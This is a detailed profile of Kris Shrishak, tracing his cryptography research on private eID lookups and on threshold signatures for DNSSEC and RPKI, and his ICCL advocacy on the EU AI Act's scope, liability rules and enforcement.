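# Kris Shrishak: from cryptography research to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties

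## Career in outline, and the Delft thesis on electronic identity (to 2016)

Kris Shrishak is a Senior Fellow at Enforce, the digital rights unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). He is a public interest technologist, someone who brings technical training to public policy. He leads ICCL's work on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, according to a biography from IHREC, Ireland's human rights commission. He previously researched cryptography, the study of how to keep information secret and prove where it came from.

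Shrishak took a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering at Anna University in India in 2014, a master's in electrical engineering at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in 2016, and a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2021. He then joined ICCL, and GRC World Forums, an event organiser, listed him as a Technology Fellow there in June 2022. He was already interested in policy during his doctorate. His author page from those years, RIPE Labs' *Kris Shrishak*, mentions internet governance and the relation between technology and human rights.

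Darmstadt's library lists Shrishak's doctoral thesis, *Practical Secure Computation for Internet Infrastructure* (Sridaran, 2021), under a second surname, as "Sridaran, Kris Shrishak". The online computer science bibliography dblp gives both forms of the name on its page *Kris Shrishak*.

ICCL is a non-profit human rights organisation in Dublin. Its founders included Kader Asmal, later a member of Nelson Mandela's cabinet, who announced its founding on 30 June 1976, and Mary Robinson, later President of Ireland. It has members and is independent of government, according to ICCL's *Independent and fearless*, and belongs to no party or denomination, according to ICCL's short history. It campaigned to legalise homosexuality, divorce and contraception, and to reform the police. Connolly (2026), in *Speech by President Catherine Connolly at ICCL 50th Anniversary Event*, listed recommendations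 on Ireland's Artificial Intelligence Bill among its current work. ICCL has also surveyed people about encrypted messaging. Brennan (2026), in *Irish public has ‘clear distrust’ of proposals to allow State access*, reported that fewer than 20% of respondents would trust law enforcement with a power to access encrypted messages without users' knowledge.

### Encryption, signatures and privacy-enhancing technologies

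Encryption turns a readable message into a scrambled one, called a ciphertext, which only the holder of the right key can turn back. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Digital signatures also use a public and a private key, but they don't hide the document being signed. The holder of the private key computes a signature on the document, and anyone with the public key can check that this holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

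Ordinary encryption protects data in transit or on a disk, but people usually have to decrypt the data before they can use it. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let people use data while revealing less of it. The US standards agency NIST defines them more broadly, as software or hardware tools that reduce or eliminate the harm to individuals when someone collects or processes their personal information. ICCL's *Media Centre* still lists PETs, alongside AI regulation, among the subjects journalists can ask Shrishak about.

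His master's thesis combines two of these technologies, homomorphic encryption and private information retrieval (PIR). Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Practical secure computation in the client server model*, another Delft thesis, gives the example of a hospital that has a cloud company run medical analyses without the company being able to read the patients' information. PIR fetches a database record without the database holder learning which one. The simplest way is to download the whole database and look up the record locally. Chor and colleagues showed in 1995 that, with a single database, no method needs less communication than this if secrecy must hold against unlimited computing power. Methods that need less communication rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for real computers to solve, and homomorphic encryption is one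 way to build such methods.

### What an identity provider can see

An electronic identity (eID) scheme lets people prove their identity online to services such as a tax office or webshop, without a separate password for each. In a federated scheme, the user logs in at an identity provider, which confirms the user's identity to the service and passes on attributes such as date of birth or city of residence. This is convenient, but the provider holds each user's attributes under a unique ID number and sees which services each person uses.

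In *Incorporating Leveled Homomorphic Encryption-based Private Information Retrieval in Federated eID Schemes*, Shrishak (2016) set out to remove that second view. He wrote the thesis, dated May 2016, in TU Delft's Cyber Security Group, with an internship at UL Transaction Security. Zekeriya Erkin supervised it for the university and Remco Schaar for the company.

In a symposium paper of the same year, *Enhancing privacy of users in eID schemes*, Shrishak, Erkin and Schaar (2016) had compared five European schemes, some in use and others still planned. They judged that the central hub of the UK's GOV.UK Verify could link a person's visits to different services and even impersonate users without detection. In the Dutch proposal, the identity provider would know which services people visited and how often. The German identity card and a card-based scheme named IRMA protected privacy better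 because the user's own card holds the attributes and the user deals with the service directly. However, a lost card is hard to cancel in such schemes because nobody can recognise it.

Others saw the same weakness. *PRIMA* (Asghar, Backes and Simeonovski, 2016) said that the prevailing technology allowed identity providers to track users' behaviour. NIST warned that an identity broker, a hub between users and services, could profile people's transactions if an operator deployed it badly.

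### The scheme

An ordinary provider keeps one row per person, with their ID number, date of birth, name and city. In Shrishak's design, which he named PReID, the provider splits up the row and stores each attribute at a separate, random position in the database. Alice's date of birth might be at position 1 and her city at position 22, with nothing to connect them. A variant saves space by storing each distinct value once, so a thousand New Yorkers share a single entry for their city. The provider can also store the attributes encrypted under the public key of the service that will read them, but users then have to know at enrolment which services they will want, and the provider needs a separate copy for each.

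The provider writes the positions to the user's smart card at enrolment, so the claim that leaked entries cannot be traced to anyone holds only if the provider keeps no copy of the list.

Suppose Alice wants to buy alcohol from a webshop.

1. The shop asks for her date of birth, sends her its public key and lists the identity providers it accepts.
2. Alice picks a provider and the shop redirects her there. The provider checks that her card is genuine, without learning whose card it is.
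3. The card encrypts the position of her date of birth, bit by bit, with the shop's public key and sends the result to the provider. An ordinary federated login has no such step.
4. The provider runs this encrypted query against every entry in the database. Out comes the date of birth, encrypted under the shop's key.
5. The provider forwards it to the shop, which decrypts it with its private key and accepts or refuses the sale.

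In standard PIR, the person who sends the query also decrypts the answer, but in Shrishak's scheme Alice sends the query and the shop decrypts the answer. The provider between them can read neither. The shop receives her full date of birth, whereas the German card would send only a yes or no to "over 18?". Shrishak left this limitation for future work.

Existing login standards such as SAML and OpenID Connect do not let the shop hand Alice a key directly, so in a modified version the provider passes on the key along with the list of attributes the shop wants. The provider therefore learns that the shop is asking for a date of birth, and it can refuse a bookshop that asks for a city of birth. In both versions the provider knows which shop is involved, but not who is logging in or which entry it has just read.

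That secret depends on two assumptions. Shrishak assumed that the provider is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can. He also required a login that does not itself reveal the user, and pointed to the chip authentication in the German identity card. Much of the anonymity therefore comes from a technology that the thesis takes as given. Without it, the provider would know at step 2 that this is Alice, and hiding the position of her date of birth afterwards would gain her little.

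### A four-row lookup

For step 4 Shrishak used a retrieval method that Doröz, Sunar and Hammouri had published in 2014. It works on bits, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For any two bits *a* and *b*, the sum *a* + *b* + 1 is then 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Write the query as bits *q<sub>k</sub>*, the number of each row *j* as bits *j<sub>k</sub>*, and the content of that row as *DB*[*j*]. The provider computes

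$$\text{answer} = \sum_{j} DB[j] \prod_{k} (q_k + j_k + 1) \pmod 2$$

The product is 1 only for the row whose every bit matches the query. Take a database of four rows, each with one stored bit, and a query for row 10:

| Row | Stored bit | Test of first bit | Test of second bit | Product | Product × stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1+0+1 = 0 | 0+0+1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1+0+1 = 0 | 0+1+1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
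| 10 | 1 | 1+1+1 = 1 | 0+0+1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1+1+1 = 1 | 0+1+1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1, which is the bit in row 10. The provider does all this without seeing the query's 1 and 0. It adds and multiplies their two ciphertexts, and every product is another ciphertext that it cannot read. It also has to process every row, because it could skip a row only if it knew Alice had not asked for it. The method therefore gets slower as the database grows.

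Multiplication also increases the random noise that every ciphertext contains, until decryption gives the wrong result. The first fully homomorphic scheme, which Craig Gentry published in 2009, can refresh a noisy ciphertext, but doing so takes a great deal of computation. Shrishak chose leveled homomorphic encryption, which omits the refreshing and supports only a fixed number of successive rounds of multiplication. If the provider multiplies in pairs, like a knockout tournament, a 16-bit row number, enough for 65,536 rows, takes four rounds, and a 32-bit one, enough for more than four billion, takes five.

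### The prototype and its limits

Shrishak programmed the query, retrieval and decryption steps in C++ and timed them on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i5 processor. The table gives the time the provider needs for one retrieval. A dash marks a combination that he did not run or that the number of rounds makes impossible.

| Entries in database | Plain, four rounds | Plain, five rounds | Encrypted, four rounds | Encrypted, five rounds |
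|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.73 s | 6.6 s | 126.8 s | 1,313.5 s |
| 1,024 | 1.47 s | 6.6 s | – | 5,300.3 s |
| 65,536 | 79.8 s | 430.87 s | – | – |
| 2 million | – | 13,626.5 s | – | – |

Plain attributes are faster because the provider can pack hundreds of them into one operation (630 with four rounds, 1,024 with five). It cannot pack already encrypted entries this way, and they also require an extra multiplication.

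On the user's side, a query for a database of up to 65,536 plain entries took 1.7 seconds to generate and was 6.35 KB in size. With five rounds, it took 16.5 seconds and was 32 KB. Shrishak calculated these sizes by dividing each ciphertext by the number of values that can share it. This is fair when many queries are sent together, but it understates the size of a single query, which by the same formula would be about 4 MB for the smaller database.

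A national scheme has millions of users, and each retrieval from a single database of two million entries took almost four hours. Shrishak therefore divided the database into segments of 65,536 entries. The provider can search each segment in about 80 seconds and can search several at once, but the user must tell it which segment to search. Two million entries make about 32 segments, so by his estimate the provider's ability to profile users rises 32-fold, and its chance of guessing the right entry is 1 in 65,536.

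That estimate is for one entry. A service that requires four attributes makes the user reveal four segment numbers, and if the entries are scattered at random, there are 32<sup>4</sup>, or about a million, possible patterns. Two million entries at four per person make half a million people, so most would have a pattern that nobody else shares, and the provider could recognise them when they came back. Keeping all of one person's entries in the same segment would avoid this, but the entries would be less scattered.

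Eighty seconds is also a long wait at a checkout. Shrishak thought the wait was reasonable in return for better privacy. He expected it to fall below three seconds, because other researchers had used graphics processors to speed up the same retrieval method by as much as 33 times, but he did not test this himself. Smart cards were another obstacle, because the public keys are megabytes in size. He suggested using a protected area of a mobile phone's processor instead, but was not sure phones could handle the random sampling the encryption needs.

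According to a footnote, a new attack that reduced the encryption scheme's security was published when Shrishak's work was already far along. He answered that the design would work with any secure leveled scheme, which is true, but the timings are for the weakened one. He had considered an alternative, though, and found its performance quite similar.

He concluded that the method can be efficient and scalable if the operators accept a partitioned database and some profiling by the provider. The conference version, *Enhancing user privacy in federated eID schemes* (Shrishak, Erkin and Schaar, 2016), is a five-page paper for the NTMS conference on mobility and security in Larnaca, Cyprus, in November 2016. Its abstract keeps the condition, describing a "practical variant" in which a provider with millions of users partitions its database.

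## Doctoral research at Darmstadt: dividing control of the internet's signing keys (to 2021)

Shrishak's doctoral thesis, *Practical Secure Computation for Internet Infrastructure*, is about the keys that protect the internet's infrastructure. He took the oral examination on 22 April 2021, and the referees were Michael Waidner and Jean-Pierre Seifert. Haya Shulman (spelled Schulmann on dblp) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology co-wrote all but one of his papers that dblp lists from these years.

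Two of the internet's security systems depend on digital signatures. DNSSEC uses them to show that answers from the internet's name system are authentic, and RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) uses them to show which network may announce which internet addresses. Shrishak argued in his thesis that the owners of domains and addresses should hold the private keys, but in practice leave them with central authorities. An authority that holds the key can make a mistake, be hacked or obey a government, and whatever it signs will still look genuine. He proposed dividing each key among several organisations so that none of them could sign alone.

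### Sharing a key without reassembling it

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result. Three colleagues could use it to learn their average salary without telling each other what they earn. Researchers worked out the theory for two parties in the 1980s, but MPC was too slow to use for many years. By 2020, when Shrishak and Shulman published the short paper *MPC for securing internet infrastructure*, it had become practical for some auctions and some machine learning. They wanted to try it on routing and the name system.

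A threshold signature is a special case of MPC. Each party's private input is a share of a signing key, and a set number of parties must work together to produce the signature.

Suppose the key is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, so that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. To divide the key among three parties so that any two can use it, we choose a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 11 + 3*x*. The first party gets *f*(1) = 14, the second gets *f*(2) = 17, which is 0, and the third gets *f*(3) = 20, which is 3. Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. The first two would compute 2 × 14 − 0 = 28, which is 11. One share alone doesn't help, because for each of the 17 possible keys there is exactly one slope that fits the share.

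If the parties had to reassemble the key for every signature, whoever did so would then hold it, and dividing it would have been pointless. They can avoid this because some calculations work directly on the shares. Suppose each party multiplies its share by 5, giving 2, 0 and 15. The first two combine their results as before and get 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, which is 5 × 11 modulo 17, without anyone computing the key, 11. In this example, anyone could still recover the key by dividing 4 by 5 modulo 17, so a real signature also mixes in a secret random number, and that number causes most of the difficulty.

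### The name system and the secret nonce

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a numeric address. Attackers can plant false answers in it, and DNSSEC lets the recipient detect them. But most domain owners pay a DNS operator to run their part of the system, and the operator then holds the signing key too. This makes the operator an attractive target, according to *Securing DNSSEC Keys via Threshold ECDSA from Generic MPC* (2020), and DNSSEC gives no protection if the operator serves false information.

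Researchers had already tried threshold signatures for DNSSEC with RSA, the older and most common signature method. Sivaraman (2018), in *DNSSEC threshold signatures idea*, asked operators on a mailing list whether they wanted a working version. Dalskov, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Securing DNSSEC Keys via Threshold ECDSA From Generic MPC*, provided a working version for ECDSA, whose much shorter signatures suit the small packets that carry DNS answers. Shrishak was a co-author, as were Claudio Orlandi and Shulman.

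An ECDSA signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, called a nonce, for every signature. The signer multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k*, takes the first coordinate *r* of the result, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}\,(H(M) + r \cdot sk) \pmod p$$

Here *H*(*M*) is a numeric fingerprint of the message, *sk* is the private key and *p* is a large prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who learns the nonce *k* can solve this equation for the key, so the parties have to keep *k* in shares too. They can add shares and multiply them by public numbers, but if each party inverted its own share of *k*, the results would not add up to the inverse of *k*.

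Earlier protocols often used specialised cryptography for this step. Dalskov and colleagues instead used an older trick by Bar-Ilan and Beaver that needs only a joint multiplication, which every general-purpose MPC system supports.

1. The parties generate shares of two random numbers *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*.
2. They reveal *c* and nothing else. Because *b* is random and secret, *c* gives away nothing about *a*.
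3. They let *a* be the inverse of the nonce. The nonce is then *b*/*c*, and since *c* is public, they already have shares of that as well.
4. Each party multiplies its share of the nonce by *G*. Combining the results reveals the point *kG*, and so *r*, but not *k*.
5. One more joint multiplication gives them shares of *sk*/*k*.

What remains is *s* = *H*(*M*) · *k*<sup>−1</sup> + *r* · (*sk*/*k*), which each party can compute on its own shares.

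In the toy example, let *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so *c* = 15. The nonce is 5/15, or 1/3, which is 6 modulo 17 because 3 × 6 = 18, or 1. The key divided by the nonce is 11 × 3 = 33, or 16. If the fingerprint is 4 and *r* is 5, the signature should be 4 × 3 + 5 × 16 = 92, or 7. If the first two parties hold 5 and 7 as their shares of the nonce's inverse, and 3 and 7 as their shares of the key divided by the nonce, the first computes 4 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 35, or 1, and the second computes 4 × 7 + 5 × 7 = 63, or 12. Together they get 2 × 1 − 12 = −10, or 7, without either of them seeing the key or the nonce.

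None of the five steps requires the message, and the first four don't require the key either, so operators can do nearly all the work in advance, while their servers are idle. When a record needs signing, each operator does a short calculation and they exchange the results.

### How fast the operators could sign

In the preprint, first posted in August 2019, Dalskov and colleagues reported that servers could prepare tens to thousands of signatures per second, depending on the network and the level of security. Signing a record then took about one round trip between the servers, or less than 0.3 milliseconds when they shared a local network. The longest round trip in their tests was 17 milliseconds within a continent and 240 milliseconds worldwide.

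The 2020 conference version has a table of the time for one complete signature with nothing prepared beforehand. Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, in *threshold ecdsa learnings*, reproduced it in a set of slides. They had an interest in it, because the protocol called DKLS is their own. These are some of its rows, in milliseconds:

| Protocol | Parties | Local network | One continent | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
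| Rep3 (honest but curious) | 3 | 2.78 | 27.22 | 367.87 |
| Mal. Rep3 (malicious) | 3 | 3.45 | 82.14 | 1,128.01 |
| MASCOT (malicious) | 2 | 6.56 | 196.19 | 2,688.92 |
| MASCOT– (malicious) | 2 | 3.61 | 54.38 | 729.08 |
| DKLS | 2 | 3.58 | 15.33 | 234.37 |
| Unbound | 2 | 11.33 | 31.08 | 490.73 |
| KZen | 2 | 310.71 | 1,282.81 | 14,441.83 |

The first four rows are from the team. "Honest but curious" means the same as in the Delft thesis, while a malicious party may break the protocol's rules. The three-party versions are safe only if no two parties collude.

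On a local network, MASCOT– is about as fast as DKLS, but over longer distances it takes more than three times as long. The preprint's abstract said the method was never slower than earlier work with the same security. That is wrong for a complete signature over a long distance, but it may still be right for signatures produced in bulk, where the abstract claimed four times the earlier rate.

MASCOT– is faster than MASCOT because it leaves out some checks on the parties' honesty. If a party cheats, the signature fails ordinary public verification and the cheater learns nothing about the key. The slides criticise another 2019 paper for using the same kind of checks, which brought a twofold overhead and more than 13 extra rounds of communication.

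The scheme needs at least two operators per domain. In July 2019, the team scanned a list of the million most popular websites and found more than one operator for 40% of the top 100, but only 3.5% of the whole list. Most owners would therefore have to find a second operator. The computers that look up names would need no change, because a threshold signature passes the same test as an ordinary one. The team built the scheme into Knot DNS, a widely used name server program. The manual for MP-SPDZ, a research toolkit, still includes instructions for running the benchmark code, under *Threshold ECDSA*. No DNS operator appears to have adopted the scheme.

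### How a registry can cut off a network

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP cannot check these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's addresses and receive their traffic. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce the block, and other networks can drop announcements that contradict the authorisation.

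Five regional internet registries hand out the addresses and are the top authorities in RPKI. One of them, RIPE NCC, serves Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Most address holders let their registry keep their signing key. If a registry replaced network A's authorisation for its address block with one for network B, A's announcement would become invalid and every network that checks would drop it. A's servers would still be running, but part of the internet couldn't reach them.

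Shrishak and Shulman (2020), in *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities*, wanted to take this power away from any single registry. They pointed out that each registry must obey the law of the country where it is based, while its members are in many countries. In 2011 the Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registration of four address blocks. RIPE NCC took the state to court and lost. Registries also make mistakes. On 1 April 2020 RIPE NCC accidentally deleted 2,669 authorisations, which it restored the next day.

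Some network operators thought the danger exaggerated. Mark (2020), writing on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, replied to a similar warning that if an authorisation disappears, the announcement reverts to "NotFound", and networks don't normally drop announcements with that status. This is a good answer to simple deletion, but it doesn't help if the registry signs a contrary authorisation, or if a broader authorisation for another network still covers the block.

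The danger also depends on how many networks check the authorisations. In 2020 Shrishak and Shulman counted only about 100 that did, out of 68,289. In *SoK*, Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner (2024) put the share at 27% and reported that almost half of all address blocks had authorisations. A registry that misused its key would now do far more damage than when Shrishak was working on the problem.

### Five registries and one signature

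In the 2020 design, each registry holds a share of every member's key. A member who wants to move addresses to another network gives consent through a separate program, which sends it to all five registries. The registry that starts the process sends the others the document to sign. Their systems automatically check the document and the consent, and reject the request if the consent is missing. Otherwise, the registries sign the document jointly using the DNSSEC team's protocol. An order to RIPE NCC alone would achieve little, because RIPE NCC could not sign a new authorisation or a revocation without the others.

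The registries would also share the key to the trust anchor, the certificate at the top of the system that everyone must accept without further proof. At present, each registry has its own trust anchor and claims the entire range of internet addresses, as Huston described in *RPKI and Trust Anchors* (2020).

Shrishak and Shulman proposed two ways to arrange this. The first keeps the present hierarchy, so large providers can still run their own certificate authority and sign for their customers, but a government could still pressure such a provider. The second removes the hierarchy and has the registries sign everything. This protects the customers too, but providers can no longer manage their own certificates.

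For the tests, they rented five servers to stand in for the registries, in Frankfurt, Virginia, Sydney, São Paulo and Mumbai. They also ran all five in Frankfurt to simulate each registry keeping a machine near the others. The table gives signatures per second.

| Protocol | Prepared, local | Signed, local | Prepared, worldwide | Signed, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir (honest but curious) | 1,020 | 769 | 265 | 3.54 |
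| Mal. Shamir (malicious) | 699 | 714 | 91 | 3.53 |
| Semi OT (honest but curious) | 1,042 | 662 | 111 | 2.05 |
| MASCOT (malicious) | 209 | 529 | 20 | 0.95 |

The two Shamir protocols keep the key safe as long as a majority of the registries are honest, and protecting them against malicious registries adds almost no overhead when they run worldwide. The other two protocols are safe even if only one registry is honest.

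The slowest protocol can sign 82,080 documents a day and the fastest 305,856. From five years of RPKI records, Shrishak and Shulman estimated that the registries would need fewer than 20,000 signatures on an average day. On 1 January 2020, the number of changes was about ten times higher, which the Shamir protocols could have handled but MASCOT could not. Shrishak and Shulman, who had lowered the average to about 8,000 using newer records, concluded in *Privacy preserving and resilient RPKI* (2021) that the system would stay efficient even with RPKI in wide use.

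However, both estimates count only the authorisations that registries added or removed. The registries would also have to jointly sign certificates, revocation lists and lists of current files, many of which they renew on a schedule even when nothing has changed, so the real load would be higher, perhaps much higher. But the tests used only one processor thread per server, so there was room to speed up the signing.

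The paper also says that the design requires no changes to RPKI, which is doubtful. The RPKI standard prescribes RSA signatures, but the tests used ECDSA, so the software that checks authorisations would have to accept a new type of signature.

### What the registries would have to agree on

The registries would have to stay in constant contact because the tested protocols stop if any participant is unavailable. One registry that lost its connection or refused to take part could hold up changes for members of all five. Shrishak and Shulman noted that other protocols can work with some parties absent.

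Someone who obtained addresses by fraud will not consent to a revocation. ARIN, the North American registry, once won back addresses obtained this way. Under the 2021 paper's proposal, the registries' staff would handle such cases and could override the missing consent if enough registries agreed. Police requests could be handled the same way. Shrishak and Shulman wrote that this would be like private regulation and would need changes in law and policy. In 2020 they had already said that their solution was purely technical and that there were legal barriers to using it.

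Shrishak also wrote a short version for network operators, which appeared in August 2020 on RIPE Labs and the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry. ATHENE (2020), a German cybersecurity research centre, announced it as the work of one of its researchers. In the comments on APNIC's *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities* (2020), one reader praised the talk it came from, and another said the proposal was no different from one by Sharon Goldberg's group at Boston University. That seems unfair, because although Goldberg's group also wanted members to consent to revocations, their system detects a revocation without consent only after it has happened, and a registry that holds a member's key could forge the consent. Shrishak and Shulman had discussed both points in their paper.

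The registries have not adopted the design. Each of the five still runs its own trust anchor, according to *pqRPKI* (2026), a proposal to prepare RPKI for quantum computers. Shulman later took a different approach. In *Pruning the Tree*, Schulmann (2025) found that software spends over 70% of its checking time reading certificates and verifying signatures, and proposed removing many of them.

### Transport protocols and the first steps towards policy

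MPC programs spend much of their time sending data. Shrishak's first Darmstadt paper, *Removing the Bottleneck for Practical 2PC* (2018), written with Shulman and Waidner, was about this delay in computation between two parties. He continued the work with Markus Brandt, Orlandi and Shulman, building a framework that lets an MPC program switch between transport protocols, the rules by which computers send data and confirm its arrival. Cryptographers usually speed up such programs by relying on stronger mathematical assumptions, which can reduce the computation or the data sent. Shrishak found in his thesis that a better transport protocol sometimes sped them up much more.

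Shrishak also co-wrote two smaller papers on signatures. One, with Michael Kreutzer, Ruben Niederhagen and Hervais Simo Fhom, described a way for readers to check a quotation against a signed original. The other, with Shulman in 2021, was about introducing quantum-resistant signatures into DNSSEC.

On 6 November 2020 Shrishak presented the DNSSEC work at a NIST workshop on threshold cryptography. The abstract of *Securing DNSSEC Keys via Threshold ECDSA from generic MPC* (Shrishak, 2020) lists what can go wrong when an operator holds the keys, from reuse of one key for thousands of domains to the takedown of domains by governments. He had made a similar point to network operators that August in the RIPE Labs version of *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities*, which describes a "power imbalance" between registries and their members, who have little recourse after a mistake or an attack. The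 author note under that article lists his research fields, including applied cryptography and network security, and already names human rights as an interest.

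## The move to ICCL and the drafting of the AI Act (2021 to early 2024)

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the day before Shrishak's doctoral examination. ICCL's biography of him gives no starting date, but the earliest ICCL document with his name appears to be a letter of 27 October 2021, which he signed as Technology Fellow. By May 2023 he was a Senior Fellow.

A grant from the European AI Fund, a group of foundations since renamed the European AI & Society Fund, probably paid for the post. The fund supported ICCL from April 2021 to October 2022. According to the fund's *Annual Report* (2021), ICCL planned to find automated decision systems that affect people's lives and to use data protection rights to demand information about them. The fund's *Impact report* (2023) mentions that ICCL hired a "highly skilled Technology Fellow", without naming him, to give legislators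 expertise they could not find outside the industry. Most of the results it lists for ICCL are changes to EU legislation, so the work seems to have moved away from the original plan.

Shrishak worked on the Act with Johnny Ryan, who had joined ICCL in August 2020 from the browser company Brave, where he ran policy. ICCL (2020) announced that a grant from the philanthropic organisation Luminate had made his appointment possible. Ryan was known for his campaign against real-time bidding, the automated advertising auctions that send many companies data on what people view online and where they are. He had also been Chief Innovation Officer at The Irish Times, according to *Johnny Ryan*, a biography published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

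Ryan now directs Enforce. ICCL lists his subjects as competition, disinformation, the media and advertising industry, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Shrishak covers AI regulation, emerging technology and PETs. Their work overlapped on the AI Act, and both signed the letters on scope and enforcement. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with ICCL*, they said in joint answers that they had "little faith in self-regulation".

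### How the draft Act worked

The Commission modelled the draft on EU product safety law. The draft banned a few uses of AI and applied most of its requirements to a list of high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants.

1. The company looks at the list and finds recruitment on it.
2. It has to manage the risks, control the quality of its data and write technical documentation.
3. It checks its own work and declares that the software complies. Only biometric systems need an outside assessor, and not even those once there are official standards to follow.
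4. It enters the software in a public EU database and puts it on sale.
5. From then on it must report serious incidents, and a national market surveillance authority can investigate. This is the ex-post enforcement.

### Scope: October 2021

The October letter went to Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act. In ICCL's *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021), Ryan and Shrishak objected to the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" in Article 3(1) of the draft. The article defined an AI system as software that used certain listed techniques and could produce outputs for such objectives.

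They feared that "a given set" would leave out systems without a fixed use, such as the text generator GPT-3, and that "human-defined" would leave out systems that set their own objectives. For example, a passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, but the car determines what to avoid on the way. They wanted the whole phrase deleted. They also wanted an outside body to assess any system without a fixed use before deployment, for all its foreseeable uses and misuses, so that its provider could not choose the lowest risk category.

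The car is not a convincing example. The definition required only that software *can* produce outputs for objectives that people set, and a car that drives to a chosen address can do that. GPT-3 is a better example, because the high-risk list lists uses, so a provider that names no use can argue that its system isn't covered.

They also objected that the draft treated each AI system in isolation, although several low-risk systems could together create a high risk. They gave no example. The draft already counted "interaction with other systems" as a possible cause of foreseeable misuse, and they proposed adding "and with other AI systems". They wanted Article 6 to include a test for dangerous combinations, and they wanted the other AI systems around a product to be monitored after its sale.

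Industry groups thought the definition of AI was far too broad. Seven national AI associations warned in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that "almost any existing and future software" could count as AI. In *EU Finally Moving Forward With Machine Learning Act* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation blamed the list of techniques, which included statistical methods and search as well as machine learning, and estimated that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for a high-risk use.

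Both sides could be right, because the associations objected to the techniques in the sentence and ICCL to the objectives. Under the draft, a simple statistical program for scoring loan applications could count as AI while a general-purpose text generator did not.

### Liability: January 2022

Shrishak alone signed ICCL's next submission, which responded to a Commission consultation on who should pay when AI causes harm. In *Recommendations on A.I. liability*, Shrishak (2022) proposed four changes to the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which made producers pay for damage from defective products.

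- Article 2 defined products as movable goods and electricity. He wanted it to include software, so that people harmed by software could claim.
- Article 6(1)(c) judged a product's safety partly by when it first went into circulation. He wanted to delete this for software, because producers can update both the code and the AI model after the sale.
- Article 7(e), the "development risk defence", let a producer off if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. He wanted to remove this defence for all AI systems.
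- The injured person had to prove the case. He wanted the defendant to carry the burden of proof when AI caused the harm.

He argued that the development risk defence rewards companies for delaying safety research, or its publication, until the product is on sale. For many products this would be a poor strategy, because universities and competitors would do the research anyway. But the data and computing power for AI safety research are concentrated in the industry, so defects that the companies don't look for may not be found.

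On the burden of proof, he gave the example of someone whose welfare claim an AI system had unfairly rejected. That person might not know the system existed, let alone how it worked. The producer is in a much better position to gather the evidence.

He added that ICCL doubted whether product liability was the right framework, because the rights at stake go beyond consumer protection. Ryan and Shrishak repeated this doubt in their next letter.

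### Enforcement: February 2022

On 15 February 2022 they wrote to the Commission's digital department. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022) starts from the Commission's case for self-assessment. The Commission had argued that regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated", so checks by the providers themselves would be reasonable if combined with "strong ex-post enforcement".

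Ryan and Shrishak replied that the draft contained no strong ex-post enforcement. The Commission expected each country to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, or at most 675 across the EU. Ryan and Shrishak thought this was far too few, and expected the authorities to have trouble recruiting experts. AI systems are also hard to inspect, and a provider from outside the EU could base its representative in whichever country had the weakest authority. They had seen many of the same problems with the GDPR.

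They proposed four sets of changes:

1. **Ex-post enforcement.** The Commission should reconvene its expert group to study the lessons of the GDPR, and consider a team of experts at EU level to support the national authorities.
2. **Self-assessment.** Article 60 required only providers of high-risk systems to register in the public database, and ICCL wanted all providers to register. Article 62 required a report on a serious incident only after the provider had found a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. ICCL feared that providers would find other explanations. It wanted a report whenever an AI system was part of what went wrong, including minor malfunctions and near-misses.
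3. **Complaints.** The draft gave the public no formal way to complain. ICCL wanted people and the organisations representing them to have this right, with deadlines for the authorities and standing in the procedure, and to be able to take providers and users of AI to court.
4. **Powers.** Article 64 let authorities ask providers for access. ICCL wanted them to be able to inspect systems remotely and without notice, enter premises such as data centres, and reverse-engineer products.

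The changes to self-assessment would have let the public and the authorities see more, but the company selling the recruitment software would still have checked its own work. The shortage of experts partly supports the Commission's argument, because if the authorities couldn't find enough of them, outside assessors would have had the same difficulty.

For its position on the authorities' powers, ICCL relied on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which already provides for unannounced inspections and reverse engineering. The draft AI Act applied that regulation to AI systems, so the authorities arguably had these powers already. But the regulation was written for physical goods, so it was reasonable to ask for an explicit power of remote inspection.

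### Technical errors: March 2022

ICCL's *Technical errors in the AI Act* (2022) is a short, unsigned notice that ICCL had told the Commission and the legislators about two unintended mistakes. It does not describe them. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) identified one as the draft's reliance on accuracy metrics.

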